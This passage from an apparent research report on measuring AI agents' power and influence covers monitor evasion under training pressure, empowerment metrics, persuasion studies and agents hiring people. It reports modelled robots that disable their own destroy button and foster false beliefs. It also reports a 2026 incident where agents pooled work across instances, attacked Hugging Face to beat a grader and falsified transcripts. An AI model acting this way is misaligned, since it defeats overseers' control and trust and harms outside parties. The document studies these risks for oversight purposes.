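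In a later accident, automated graders that help set the reward read the chains of thought in some of OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors worked, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitoring to get worse if training puts enough pressure on the reasoning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, outside reviewers at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

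The two results are compatible if the amount of training pressure matters. Baker and colleagues deliberately rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor, whereas OpenAI's accidental graders presumably rewarded the model less for changing its reasoning. But nobody has established how much pressure causes damage, so a developer who finds none after one accident can't assume that the next will be harmless too.

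Ordinary training, in which graders don't see the reasoning, appears safer. OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and finds that reinforcement learning at current scales does not meaningfully reduce it. That finding is based on average results from two large training runs, and monitorability did decline on some tasks. Where the models could manage with less reasoning, they wrote less as training went on, so monitors had less to read. A more capable model needs written reasoning for fewer tasks, so average monitorability may fall as models improve.

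Developers can make models somewhat easier to monitor by using more computing time. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

### Rewarding the monitor for being right

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards a model when a monitor is right about it, rather than punishing the model for getting caught. In its experiments, the monitor sees the model's reasoning but not the final answer, and predicts whether a target outcome will occur, such as sandbagging (giving a wrong answer when the model could give the right one). A separate verifier sees the answer but not the reasoning, and checks whether the outcome occurred.

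The table compares the paper's reward with an invented penalty of 2 for every flag.

| Target outcome occurs | Monitor predicts it | Simple penalty on flags | Reward in *Learning to Be Monitored* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −2 | +4 |
| Yes | No | 0 | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 | −2 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

Under the simple penalty, a misbehaving model gains 2 points if the monitor misses it. Under the other scheme it loses 6, because it forgoes the 4 points for a correct prediction and is penalised 2 for the miss. This removes the direct incentive to evade the monitor. But visible misbehaviour earns more than good behaviour, so the scheme trains a model to be readable and needs something else to make it behave well. The paper includes no separate reward for accuracy and acknowledges that its design does not guarantee that the model will stay good at its tasks.

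The same scheme would be hard to build for a power metric. The verifier can check whether an answer is wrong, but an overseer would already need a better measure of the agent's influence to check whether a power reading is accurate.

### OpenAI's rule for graders

OpenAI's policy is to keep chains of thought away from its graders, and the accident did not change that. The company repeated the rule on September 29, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. Graders would still penalise models that try to exploit their test environments.

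The division is not strict. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring that can automatically pause a training run, and thresholds that block progress if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. Neither has to enter the reward, but retrying after a blocked run still selects for models that pass. A model could pass because it no longer recognises tests or because it no longer mentions them. This selection pressure is much weaker than a penalty at every training step, since developers can repeat a large run only a few times.

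OpenAI therefore has to keep checking whether its monitors still work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also released many of its monitorability tests, along with results for several earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5, which should let outsiders see any decline from one model to the next.

Outside assessors have only begun to check the training itself. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will examine whether training gave models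 an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Both checks could miss a model that sends requests through colleagues with no thought of deceiving anyone, because training happened to reward it.

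## Models and experiments that reward human power instead

The penalties and monitors in those experiments all measured the AI system. A developer could instead measure how much power people have and reward the system for raising that number or keeping it from falling.

### The case for measuring people's power

A metric of human power measures the harm itself. Suppose the office agent persuades three colleagues to let it manage their budgets. This doesn't appear in the agent's own spending account, whether it wrote to them directly, spread the work over forty instances or set up a helper. A metric of the colleagues' power should fall in all three cases, because it measures what they can still do, regardless of how they lost control of their budgets.

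Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* cites research suggesting that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. An assistant that keeps many options open can still be useful, because it doesn't need to know which one a person will choose.

One commenter in an online discussion goes further and considers empowerment (the most information that someone's actions can carry about the future) about as hard to game as a metric can be. Agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things first, such as resources and survival. The commenter reasons that their behaviour converges on gaining empowerment as they become more capable, so a person's empowerment is the best stand-in for goals that nobody can write down. The commenter grants that practical approximations of empowerment could be gamed. The commenter also expects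 an AI with this objective to empower itself first and humanity afterwards, which would alarm anyone worried about the AI's own power.

The convergence also applies only to means. People with different goals may all want money, but they spend it on different things, and an assistant has to protect their ability to do so. In the board-of-switches example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the person with more empowerment can reach none of their goals. Empowerment is calculated exactly in that example, so a better approximation wouldn't help.

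The same researchers derive a one-sided link between empowerment and the ability to attain many goals. A person who can reliably attain many goals reveals through their actions which one they are pursuing, and empowerment is an upper limit on how much their behaviour can reveal. A person with low empowerment therefore can't reliably attain many goals, but a person with high empowerment may not be able to either. This makes empowerment more useful as a warning when it is low than as a target to increase.

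### From one goal to a whole population

The formula given earlier for one person's power is the second of four steps in Heitzig and Potham's metric. A goal is any condition that the world might satisfy, and every possible state has to satisfy at least one goal on the list. The first step gives each goal a value between 0 and 1:

C(s, g) = 1 if state s satisfies g; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(next state, g)

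C is 0 if the episode ends before the person reaches the goal. The expected value depends on the robot's model of how a person pursuing g would act, and on what other people and the robot are likely to do.

The second step applies the earlier formula, I = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ, which gives 2 bits for four certain and immediate goals. If each goal takes one step to reach, γ is 0.9 and ζ is 2, the result is log₂(4 × 0.81), or about 1.7 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, so that a person has −2 bits if chance alone decides which of the four goals comes true and each C is therefore 1/4.

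The third step combines people:

P = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξI)

The parameter ξ sets how much extra weight the least powerful people get. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1 bit. If one has 3 bits and the other 1, the aggregate falls to about 0.7 bits, and if one has 4 and the other none, it falls to about −0.1. Making a very powerful person more powerful barely changes the aggregate.

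This protects the weakest people only up to a point. At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can offset the loss of someone's last bit, but raising two such people above 2 bits each would offset it. The designer would need a ξ of about 20 to rule out the trade when a million such people stand to gain.

The last step covers time. In its simplest version:

L = −log₂ of the expected sum, over future moments, of (discount) × 2^(−ηP)

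Here η makes steady power score higher than power that peaks and dips. With no discount and η = 1, an aggregate of 1 bit at each of two moments gives L = 0, while 2 bits followed by 0 bits gives about −0.3.

### How a robot would pursue this objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham predict what a robot would do if it tried to raise the metric L. They proved some of these predictions for toy models, while others are conjectures that they illustrated with an earlier version of the metric.

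| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited menu | Proof for a toy model |
| Asks for confirmation | Toy model, solved partly by computer |
| Commits in advance to its responses | Proof for one perfectly rational person |
| Allows pausing but prevents its own destruction | Toy model, with approximations and simulation |
| Follows social norms | Conjecture, with an informal example |
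| Fosters false beliefs about other people | Conjecture, with a worked example |
| Gains more power than the person | Conjecture, with a worked example |

In the menu model, each option leads to a different goal and the person sometimes picks the wrong one. They choose correctly from k options with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The metric is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options and 2.4 bits of power, compared with 1.8 bits for 5 options and 1.5 bits for 100. A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options. But many people would find even 19 options overwhelming, and a person choosing from them gets what they want only 53 percent of the time. With ζ = 2, the success rate at the metric's peak stays near one half for any larger β.

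If a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, asking once whether they are sure raises the eventual chance of the right result from 90 to about 99 percent. Each question takes time, and with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, asking once is best. The 2025 version gives two as the best number of questions because its formula omits the delay in the final, successful round.

Commitments help because people can plan around them. Suppose a robot will do task A if the person presses one button and task B if they press the other, but the buttons have no labels. The person has to guess, so each goal has a 50 percent chance of being met and their power is −1 bit. Labeling the buttons raises their power to 1 bit if the person never presses the wrong one. More generally, a robot that can bind itself loses nothing by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway, if the person is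 perfectly rational and has no goals about the commitment itself.

The results on shutdown are less reassuring. The robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. In most cases it disables only the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In one simulation, the person can attain about 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. If the robot expects the person to press pause more than about once in eleven steps, it disables that button too, so the people who pause it most often are the most likely to lose that option. The model assumes that people press each button at a fixed rate, so it can't represent someone who presses a button because the robot is doing harm.

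This behaviour arises because the metric's first step counts a goal as attainable even if people can attain it only while the robot cooperates. A robot that grants every request gives people a lot of measured power, but they lose all of it if the robot stops. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people, which should discourage it from making them dependent on it.

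In Heitzig and Potham's example of false beliefs, two people can each insist on their own plan or yield. If both insist, each has a 1/6 chance of success. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both yield, each has a 3/4 chance. With accurate beliefs about each other, one insists and the other yields. But if the robot convinces each that the other will insist, both yield. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises their aggregate power from −3.3 to −1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this deception is undesirable, since it happens only when it raises total power. They also propose a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot expects.

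In the example of power-seeking, a robot opens boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. Suppose every box holds ten switches and a person can read the labels on only three. The robot hands over those three and keeps the other seven, because passing on switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. After five boxes, the person controls 15 switches and the robot controls 35. The robot has no reason to use its switches in this example, but the metric of human power wouldn't show that it had them. An overseer worried about what the robot might do later still needs to measure the robot's own power.

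### The locked door

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper also includes a simulation in which one robot and one person share a small grid, with a locked door between the person and their goal. The robot doesn't know the goal and treats every open cell as a possible one. It first learns how a person would move towards each cell, then learns by trial and error which of its own actions raise the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

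The simulation shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without a reward for any particular goal. It is weak evidence about gaming, because the obvious way to raise the measured power, opening the door, also really benefited the person. The grid had no second person to harm and no shutdown button to disable, so the simulation didn't test the more worrying predictions.

### Helping one person at another's expense

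*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. Its Disempower-Grid is a set of small grids in which a simulated user and bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. An assistant learns to move boxes that can block their way. One version of the assistant earns reward for the user's effective empowerment, and another infers the user's goal and helps them reach it. Neither version's reward includes the bystander.

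They define disempowerment by comparison with a reference assistant in the same grid:

Disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Both terms add up effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The reference assistant chooses its actions at random. For each row, the table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which disempowerment was positive.

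| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some push-only layouts, the assistant trained on empowerment moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant never freed them because the user had nothing to gain from it.

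Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Some actions raise the user's long-run empowerment while lowering the bystander's by at least δ. If the trained assistant takes η more of these actions than the reference assistant, and its other actions raise the bystander's empowerment by at most ε in total, then it disempowers the bystander whenever ηδ > ε. For example, 20 extra actions that each lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.05 bits outweigh gains of up to 0.9 bits. The theorem mostly adds up losses and gains. It doesn't predict how often training will produce such actions, so the experiments matter more.

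The rate for the assistant trained on empowerment fell from 56 to 31 percent when it could move any box instead of only adjacent ones, so greater capability did not always make things worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. For the last row, they suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The assistant trained on empowerment has less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. Both explanations came after the results, and the drop from 31 to 27 percent is within sampling error.

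The choice of reference also affects that row, because an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. The empowerment estimate tries each first move and then has everyone, including the assistant, move randomly for the rest of a three-step window, so it detects a box in a doorway but misses a trained assistant's habit of closing the doorway whenever the bystander approaches. The percentages also don't describe shared spaces in general, because the generator is designed to start the user where boxes can trap them.

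### Missing people, mistaken models and gaming

Disempower-Grid shows the harm that can result when a metric leaves someone out. The assistant can really increase the user's power while reducing the bystander's, so it isn't gaming the metric. The obvious remedy is to count the bystander too. In a separate set of 110 layouts, the assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106. When Yang and colleagues trained it on the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula would go further by giving the weaker person more weight. Both approaches require someone to list the people who count, and an office agent's emails may reach many people who aren't on the list.

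A metric that includes everyone can still mismeasure what they can do. Suppose the robot in the menu example believes that β is 5 when it is really 3. It offers 147 options and calculates that the person has 5.2 bits of power. In fact, they pick the right option 12 percent of the time and have 1.1 bits, less than half of what the 19-option menu would have given them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce such convenient but inaccurate models, which they call "wishful thinking". Their 2025 version deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that people expect the worst from anything the robot hasn't ruled out, because this encourages the robot to make commitments.

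The list of goals can mislead in the same way. If a designer splits one goal into ten variants, such as ten shades of paint for the same wall, a person who controls the paint gains up to 3.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state its own goal, so that nobody has to choose the list. The count would then depend on how finely the world model divides states, which they name as another possible source of error.

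The robot can game these errors when it can choose situations in which the model overestimates people. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with circumstances, which gives the robot a reason to seek conditions in which people think clearly. If the model mistook fast clicking for clear thinking, the robot could raise the power reading by hurrying people, and training would reinforce this behavior even though they had gained no power. Neither team set out to test for this, and neither the locked door nor Disempower-Grid provides evidence of it.

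Partly because of this risk, Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot always to take the highest-scoring action. That action may only seem empowering, because the model is wrong or the metric misses some aspect of power. Their robot instead chooses at random but favours better scores, with probabilities proportional to 2^(b × score). If b is 5, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely.

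But a robot that chooses softly will sometimes take actions that the metric correctly rates as terrible. Heitzig and Potham return to the boxes of switches and suppose that some switches destroy the world. The robot could eventually flip one by mistake, so it should stop opening boxes once they hold too many. Yet the more softly it chooses, the more likely it is to open the next box anyway. They suggest that the robot should plan as if its future self will make many mistakes, but choose more decisively when it acts.

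## Studies of influence that works through people

When a colleague buys a laptop on an agent's advice, the decision is partly the colleague's own. To measure the agent's influence, an overseer has to work out how much of the decision to attribute to the advice.

### One recommendation, three readings

Suppose a shop's assistant recommends a laptop to 1,000 customers who had each chosen a different one, and 100 of them switch to it.

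A permission count does not measure the outcome. With the weights given earlier, an assistant that can read the catalogue (1) and write messages to customers (3) scores 4 whether no customers switch or all of them do, because the authority to buy belongs to the customers.

Counting changed decisions gives 100. This is too high if some customers would have switched anyway, perhaps after reading a review. It can also be too low, since a before-and-after count misses any customer who was about to drop a plan but went ahead with it because the assistant praised it.

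The shop can estimate what people would have done otherwise by withholding the recommendation from another 1,000 randomly chosen customers. If 60 of them switch to the same laptop, the assistant's influence is 100 − 60 = 40 purchases.

This comparison comes closest to measuring influence as defined earlier, the difference an agent's actions make, but it captures only the net difference. If the recommendation won over 70 customers and put off 30 who would otherwise have switched, the result would still be 40, although the assistant changed 100 decisions. An agent that pushed half its users one way and half the other could score zero. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 64 even with groups this large.

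The reading also depends on the baseline, as it does in attainable utility preservation. If the assistant sells 40 extra laptops and a human salesperson would have sold 30 extra with the same pitch, the assistant adds only 10. The reading is also the same whether the assistant sells those laptops by mentioning a real discount or by lying about the battery, so a penalty on every decision it changes would suppress useful advice along with manipulation.

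### When there is only one decision

Control groups require many similar decisions. An agent that persuades one finance director to raise its budget leaves the overseer with a single case.

Causal theory offers a measure for single cases. *FunnelAudit* (2026) adopts Chockler and Halpern's approach, in which a cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause became decisive. Suppose five managers approve a purchase unanimously, and one of them would have voted no without an agent's message. Two others would have to change their votes before that manager's vote decided the result, so the agent's responsibility is 1/3. If the vote had been 3–2 with that manager in the majority, it would be 1. If five instances of the agent had each persuaded a different manager in the unanimous vote, each would score 1/3,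 although together they decided the result.

*FunnelAudit* applies this idea to recommender systems, where an auditor can rerun the stages with different settings and check whether an item still reaches the top of the list. When the agent sends a message to a finance director, an auditor can't rerun her decision and would have to guess what she would have decided without the message. The score would depend on that guess.

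Asking people to judge causation may introduce a bias. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that tells a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, which the person then does without help. On average, they rated the person's causal role at 83 and the AI's at 57, with a similar gap in blame. But their counterfactual judgements, about whether the outcome depended on each party, did not differ between the two. Blaming the person more may be fair, but overseers who estimate an AI's influence the way these participants assigned causation will get a lower figure than they would from the counterfactual comparison.

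### How persuasive current models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used control groups to measure persuasion, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

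| Persuader | Extra shift in agreement compared with control, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

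The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

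The fourth experiment measured how much people donated to charity. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is only partly reassuring for limiting an agent's power, because an agent may need a person's agreement just once, to approve a payment or share a password. People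 may also resist more when they have more to lose than the £1 at stake in the experiment.

The control chatbot and the persuasive AI would have the same permission score because both could only write text to one person, yet the persuasive AI moved opinions by 13 points more.

The number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion across the experimental conditions, so counting claims looks like a better monitor, but nobody was penalising claims at the time. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, so an agent trained to make fewer claims might still find ways to influence what people do. It might, for example, tailor messages to the reader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on tailoring. Matz and others found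 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg's group found only small effects.

If crossing a threshold triggers human review, an agent could also try to persuade the reviewer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it. Their participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with strangers, and a trained reviewer who expects manipulation may be harder to persuade.

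### Conversations in which people hand over decisions

People often ask AIs for advice on personal matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and others in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These reports alone don't show how many of those people had already planned to do what the AI suggested.

The largest study of ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in the rest from none to severe.

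More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a severe case rated as moderate still counts as agreement. The study is therefore better evidence of which patterns occur than of their exact rates.

According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to replace their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 percent they had taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message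 Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people never return to the chat to report what happened.

Users mostly asked for this influence. They wanted Claude to tell them who was right or to write a difficult message, and they usually accepted what it gave them. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through flattery, by confirming what they already suspected. A count of changed decisions would miss much of this influence, because flattery strengthens beliefs that users already hold.

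A metric of human power might also miss influence that works through people. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on which goals a person could attain, so it might not fall when someone sends a breakup message that Claude wrote, since she could still have written her own. Sharma and colleagues instead define disempowerment in a situation by what happens to people rather than by what they can still do.

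### What user approval rewards

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average. They approved less often than average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but more often than average when they seemed to have acted on false beliefs, perhaps because they still held those beliefs.

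Developers who trained on these approval ratings might reward assistants for taking over people's decisions. The ratings don't establish that, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that handed the decision back. People who want a firm answer may also give higher ratings in general.

The researchers came closer to testing it with a preference model, which predicts the replies people prefer and can supply the reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

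That result is evidence that this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, does not strongly favour influence. A model trained only on thumbs-up ratings might behave differently, and training an assistant for thousands of steps might have different effects from choosing among finished replies. The preference model also did little to discourage disempowering replies, so a similar reward would probably not stop an assistant under a permission penalty from steering users instead.

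### Agents that hire people

An agent can also pay people to act for it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks visible there on February 20. Of these, 99 came through software connections rather than the ordinary website. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another, apparently a coding assistant, offered seven software and design jobs, and a third posted a task to deliver an item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time.

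This is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence that an AI decided to hire anyone. A person can write a script that posts tasks, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out human operators behind the accounts. The site's labels don't help, because 300 of the 303 tasks were marked as posted by a human. A worker who accepts a job therefore can't reliably tell who is giving the instructions.

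The law gives little guidance on who is responsible. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary in the legal publication JURIST, points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, and that nobody wrote contract or labour law for an agent that hires people.

A spending ledger records hiring, but the amount spent is a poor measure of the influence gained. The median price on the site was $25 per worker, so the office agent could hire four people within its $100 cap. The ledger would show $100 whether they photographed four shopfronts or each asked a different manager to approve a $10,000 order. A permission count would add perhaps 3 points for access to the site, regardless of what the workers could do with their own accounts and identities. Campaign finance rules face a similar problem with straw donors, who give someone else's money in their own names.

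### Whether a penalty would send agents through people

None of these studies placed an agent under a power penalty. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, Claude's users sought its advice, and nothing suggests that the accounts on RentAHuman were avoiding a cap on their power. The studies show that agents can exert influence through people, sometimes cheaply, but not that a penalty leads them to do so.

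Testing for displacement would require varying the penalty and the agent's access to people separately. Suppose a firm trains two versions of its office agent, one with a penalty on recorded spending and one without, and delivers each version's messages to a random half of the staff it tries to contact. With the unpenalised agent, 30 percent of the staff who get its messages order equipment, compared with 20 percent of those who don't, so its influence through colleagues is 10 percentage points. If the gap for the penalised agent is 25 points, the penalty has moved influence into a channel that recorded spending doesn't include, but if the gap is still 10, the penalised agent relies on colleagues no more than the unpenalised one does. Staff who pass the messages on would make both gaps look smaller, so the firm would do better to randomise whole offices than individuals.

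## Incidents in 2026 involving many instances or outside people

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents trying to pass a hacking test pooled work across many instances or tried to act through outsiders. The incidents were on a much larger scale or involved more real people than the experiments described so far. Neither shows gaming of a power metric, because nobody was penalising or capping the agents' power, but both left records detailed enough to estimate what such a metric would have shown.

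### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which left many agents with tasks they couldn't solve honestly.

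*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents in a shared system. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

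The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. As part of this search, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on July 11, hoping to learn how the grader worked. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack.

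OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have earned full marks just by submitting the answer. A monitor may therefore create pressure if the agents believe that somebody will act on its readings, even if nobody does. A developer who keeps a power metric out of the training reward can't assume that agents will ignore it.

### One agent's share of the work

One agent organised much of this effort. It joined the board on July 9 with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes, and began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it made about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods, with its share falling from closer to 20 percent at the start to about 5 percent by July 11. Other agents passed on the work it assigned, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an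 assignment that traced back to it.

The second figure doesn't necessarily mean that delegation multiplied the coordinator's influence. If each agent receives four assignments and one in ten assignments comes from the coordinator, 34 percent of agents would receive at least one from the coordinator by chance, even if no agent passed anything on. The sample also had only 30 agents, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent.

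It is also unclear whether stopping the coordinator would have changed much. Many agents were already working on these projects before it started assigning them, and others did most of the organising once the attack on Hugging Face began.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to end their own runs. In one kind, an agent submitted its task early and arranged for information about the grading to reach agents that were still running. A lone agent can't get this information, because grading starts only after it has stopped. Like the door that needs two instances, the experiment needs both an agent that submits and an agent that waits.

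The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent argued that the volunteer had already spoiled its chances by seeing the answer, while the experiment "saves hundreds".

Behaviour like this weakens a penalty applied to each instance separately. Suppose an instance has a 5 percent chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 200 other instances by one percentage point each. The group would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain 2. Even if that instance also incurred a penalty worth one pass, the group would be 0.95 passes ahead. An instance that cares about the others' results would run the experiment, and the group could route every penalised action through whichever instance was least likely to pass.

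The agents weren't always selfless, though. The one that first proposed these grading experiments cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Several volunteers believed they would fail anyway. A penalty during training might also work better than a cap at run time. Training changes the weights that all copies of a model share, so penalising volunteers could make every copy less willing to volunteer.

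### Falsified transcripts

Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found falsified entries in at least 96, or about 7 percent. Some transcripts showed a different command from the one that ran, and others showed output that the command hadn't produced. All the cases found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The agents were trying to fool an imagined grader, and only rarely reasoned about deceiving people. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed at least one known case and more skilful falsification would be harder to spot.

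This is a problem for any metric calculated from an agent's own records, such as EELMA's estimate of effective empowerment. If the transcript shows a harmless command in place of the real one, EELMA would score an action that never happened. The errors would be systematic, because an agent under a power cap would have the most reason to falsify the actions that used the most power.

The message board provided a partial check because it was separate from the transcripts. The investigators' software traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that sent each one. But agents tried to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw no attempt succeed, though they could not rule out that one had.

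### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover around 30 percent of the relevant activity. The final set of transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. The investigators could not query the internal research model that made up about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. The other agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in their report.

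Their agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also excluded events after July 13, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they were slow to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The numbers of messages and of agents on the board come mostly from simple text searches, so they are more reliable than the findings that depend on the model's judgement, which include the figure of 700 attackers, the coordinator's share of assignments and the accounts of the agents' motives.

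### What metrics would have shown during the attack

Nobody calculated a power metric while this was happening, so what follows is inference.

Counting each instance's permissions would probably have given every agent a similar, low score at first. Agents could post to the board using the access they already had for installing software, so the count would not have distinguished the 1,200 agents on the board from the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The count would have risen when agents found working login credentials for Hugging Face, but only if the overseer included permissions that nobody had granted. In that case, adding up the scores would have counted a shared credential once for every agent that could use it.

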